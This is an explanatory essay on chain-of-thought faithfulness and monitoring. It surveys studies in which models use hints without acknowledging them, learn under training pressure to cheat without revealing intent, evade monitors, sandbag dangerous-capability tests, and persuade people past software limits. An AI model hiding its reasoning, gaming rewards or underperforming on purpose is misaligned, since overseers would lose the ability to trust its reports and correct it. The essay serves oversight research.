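Since 2024, proofs have become much cheaper to produce. Klein's team needed years to verify seL4, while agents now verify small programs for about a dollar each. This makes it more realistic to verify the software that limits what an AI system can do, for example by keeping it from opening a network connection. Verifying that software doesn't answer Dickson's objection, because the system might persuade a person to open the connection, and nobody has a specification of human behavior that would rule that out.

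## Whether the written reasoning is the reasoning that produced the answer

A valid proof supports its theorem whatever led the model to write it, and a valid chain of thought supports its conclusion in the same way. But an overseer may also want to use the chain of thought as evidence of why the model chose this answer, what it left out and what it will do next. Checking the steps doesn't settle any of these questions.

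Suppose the prompt for the $14.40 shirt problem also includes a note saying that a professor thinks the original price was $36. The model writes the same three steps as before, and every step passes. It may have calculated the price, or it may have taken $36 from the note and written a calculation that leads there, and the text is identical either way. To find out which happened, somebody has to change the note to $24 and see whether the answer changes.

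### Hints that models used but didn't mention

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes hints that Anthropic has used in such tests in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. One said that a Stanford professor favored answer A. Others put the answer in the question's metadata, in grading code that accepted only A, or in a message saying that the model had gained unauthorized access to it.

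Models usually did not acknowledge the hints. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time, while *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a rate below 20% for reasoning models. The two summaries probably cover different models and hints. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) reports that further training on tasks with checkable answers helped at first, but that the gains then leveled off.

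These hints were very easy to use. A model that reads "the answer is A" can act on it without writing anything down, so its failure to mention the hint may be weak evidence of how it would handle a plan that takes many steps.

### When the model has to write to think

METR tested this by making the hints harder. It chose mathematics problems that the model had failed ten times out of ten, then added a hint that took some work to use, such as a brainteaser whose solution, plus 4, was the answer. A model that got the problem right had almost certainly used the hint. In 21,272 runs, the hint was too hard for the model to use without a chain of thought. The model plausibly hid its steps and failed to mention the hint in only three of these runs, and METR may have mislabeled those three.

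This result depends on a generous definition. A model could pass by writing "in a dream I saw I was supposed to multiply 8 and 2" and then doing the arithmetic, since the steps are visible even though the explanation is false. Models often failed when METR required them to acknowledge the clue, even if it was complex. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may have made them more open about doing so.

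Another model, reading only the problem and the response, flagged 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 3.8% of those that didn't. Despite this accuracy, it would produce many false alarms if clue use were rare. If one run in 1,000 used a clue, the detector would flag about 3,900 of 100,000 runs, and only about 99 of those would have used one.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found a much less reassuring case. They asked Qwen3-8B to diagnose thyroid conditions from patient records, sampling up to 2,000 responses with and without a given fact. For example, if the model were right 50% of the time when the record included the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it didn't, sex must have contributed to at least (50 − 40)/50, or 20%, of the right answers when it was included. In the actual results, sex contributed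 to at least 19% of the right answers, and an entry about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, to at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never presented either as a reason.

The reasoning was necessary here, because the researchers counted only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without it. They also tested whether the patient's sex affected only the final choice. They took reasoning written without that information, stopped it where the answer had settled, and then added the patient's sex to the record. This produced only about 7% of the full effect (14% for the thyroxine entry). Most of the influence therefore came through the reasoning, which these details apparently shaped without appearing in it.

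The two studies are compatible. A model has to work on METR's brainteaser to solve it, but a patient's sex can influence a long argument that is about hormone levels. Bürger and colleagues suggest that monitoring will become reliable when the model has to spend many consecutive steps on what the monitor is looking for. They haven't tested that, and their largest model had 31 billion parameters.

### Readers who already know the answer

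A monitor may miss the evidence even when the text contains it. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from three leading models. Of the 154 solutions with the right answer, 24 contained a false step. Eight models then looked for errors, first without the answer and later with an answer they could trust.

Knowing the answer raised the monitors' balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on faulty and sound solutions, from 64% to 80%. But nearly all the improvement in finding errors came from solutions with wrong answers. The monitors got no better at finding false steps in solutions with right answers, and may have become slightly worse.

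In another test, the researchers told seven of the monitors that a solution's wrong answer was correct. The share of these faulty solutions they flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, although the reasoning was the same. An end-to-end formal proof also assures a reader that the answer is correct, so an overseer who wants a model to look for errors in the informal argument should have it do so before telling it that Lean has accepted the conclusion. The sample of 24 is small, however, and the lead author had to settle 16 of the labels.

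Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, found similar leniency in a panel of three models that judged security analyses of computer code. The panel saw the code, the reasoning and a reference answer, but marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as wrong. It unanimously accepted one analysis's claim that null characters inside a string would make a program reserve too little memory for two copies of it. The claim is false because the function that measures the string and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. A formal model of those functions could have refuted the claim, so checking the steps would help a monitor in this case too.

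### Longer reasoning and newer models

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations of whether a monitor can predict properties of a model's behavior, such as whether it cheated. In almost every setting, reading the chain of thought worked much better than looking only at actions and outputs, and longer reasoning was easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger one's performance while being easier to monitor, but it used more computation. Two large training runs did not clearly reduce monitorability, but OpenAI warned that training on a much larger scale might.

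In September 2026, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The decrease held at most output lengths, so shorter reasoning can't fully explain it. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that such models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of this evidence comes from tests that instructed the model to evade monitors, and Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI nevertheless concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

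### What rewards do to the text

Rewarding checkable steps could make a chain of thought more orderly and complete. It could also teach a model to leave out anything the checker can't verify, including the consideration that decided the answer. Researchers have found evidence for the first effect, but the evidence for the second comes from other kinds of reward.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured two properties separately. To find out whether the text drives the answer, they cut it off after each token and made the model answer at once. If p_k is the probability of the final answer after k of the T tokens, the score is

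(1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T),

where JS measures how far apart the two probabilities are. A score near 0 means that the model had in effect decided before it started writing. To find out whether a reader could check the text, they removed the answer from it and gave the rest to another model, with and without the question. The text passed if that model reached the same answer both times.

They trained a small model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only right answers. The first score fell on 19 of the 40 kinds and the second on 17. When they added either score to the reward, both scores generally rose and accuracy stayed about the same. The text also contained more of the intermediate results needed to solve the puzzle. But text can lead to an answer without revealing everything that influenced it, as the example of the patient's sex shows, so high scores on both measures don't rule out a hidden influence.

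Other rewards have had mixed effects on order and length. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports that rewarding reasoning that other models can follow made it more direct, with less backtracking, but that this reward conflicted with the one for right answers. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a small model rewarded only for its steps wrote longer solutions than one rewarded only for its answers, and some of the extra steps were probably unnecessary. Tidier reasoning may also be less informative if the abandoned attempts would have shown an overseer what the model was trying to do.

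Penalizing a model for stating a consideration in its reasoning can remove it from the text without stopping it from influencing the answer. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *CoT Monitoring*, trained models with a reward that included a monitor of the chain of thought. Light training reduced cheating, but with too much, the models learned to cheat without revealing their intent.

Penalizing only the output can have a similar effect. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes a test in which a model could find the answer only in a hint, and lost reward if its output mentioned the hint. The model kept using the hint but mentioned it much less often in its reasoning, even though the penalty applied only to the output. The paper's abstract gives two reasons: a habit learned for outputs can spread to the reasoning, and harmless-looking reasoning makes harmless-looking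 output more likely, so training reinforces that reasoning too. The model did not need to write down the omitted material to complete the task.

None of these experiments used a proof checker. The March study of logic puzzles did, and its stepwise reward made solutions sounder, but that reward also gives a model a reason to omit steps the prover can't verify. Suppose a model honestly lists "I chose this because the question seems to expect it" as a step. A right answer would earn 0.3 with the remark and 1 without it. The ordinary reasoning before the list might still contain the remark, unless the habit of omission spreads as it did in the hint experiment. The danger is plausible, but the study did not test for hidden influences.

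Training on mathematics doesn't reliably make a model more open either. Xiong and colleagues scored openness by multiplying the share of hint-influenced answers that a monitor caught by the share of other answers that it correctly cleared. Training on mathematics raised this score by 0.11 in the first 300 steps, then lowered it by 0.04 over the next 500. Training on a mixture of subjects raised it by 0.15 and then 0.09 over the same periods. Instruction-following tasks helped most consistently, perhaps because they require the model to pay close attention to its prompt.

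Developers may also train on the reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that an error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function in training that affected three Claude models. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports no clear loss of monitorability after similar accidents. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood replies that the effect on the rewards could have been too weak for OpenAI to detect but strong enough to do serious damage.

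### A counterexample and a failed test

For some tasks, the model's motives hardly matter. When Buzzard accepted the answer to Grothendieck's question, he wanted only a proof that a counterexample existed. A deceptive model could have looked for a bug in the kernel, but checking the proof with more kernels guards against that without anyone having to understand the model's intentions.

Suppose a developer tests whether a model knows enough to help someone make a biological weapon, and the model gets most of the questions wrong. It may lack the knowledge, or it may be sandbagging (doing badly on purpose). A checker could confirm which answers are wrong, but that wouldn't help the developer decide between these explanations. The wrong answers are harmless in themselves, as Bürger and colleagues point out, and the danger lies in why the model gave them. If it was sandbagging, it might give the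 right answers to someone else after release.

There is therefore a strong case for looking at motives in the second task, but a chain of thought may not reveal them. Bürger and colleagues say earlier attempts to detect sandbagging this way had mixed results, and Xiong and colleagues found that training one model on science questions made its sandbagging much harder to detect. OpenAI's monitors did better when they could ask follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" The models' reasoning in response to these questions helped the monitors more than their answers did, which suggests that the models were less open in what they told the user. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues list other evidence a monitor can use, including the model's actions and internal activations. A developer who suspects sandbagging will probably need several kinds of evidence,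 because a model hiding what it knows has a reason to hide it in its written reasoning too.
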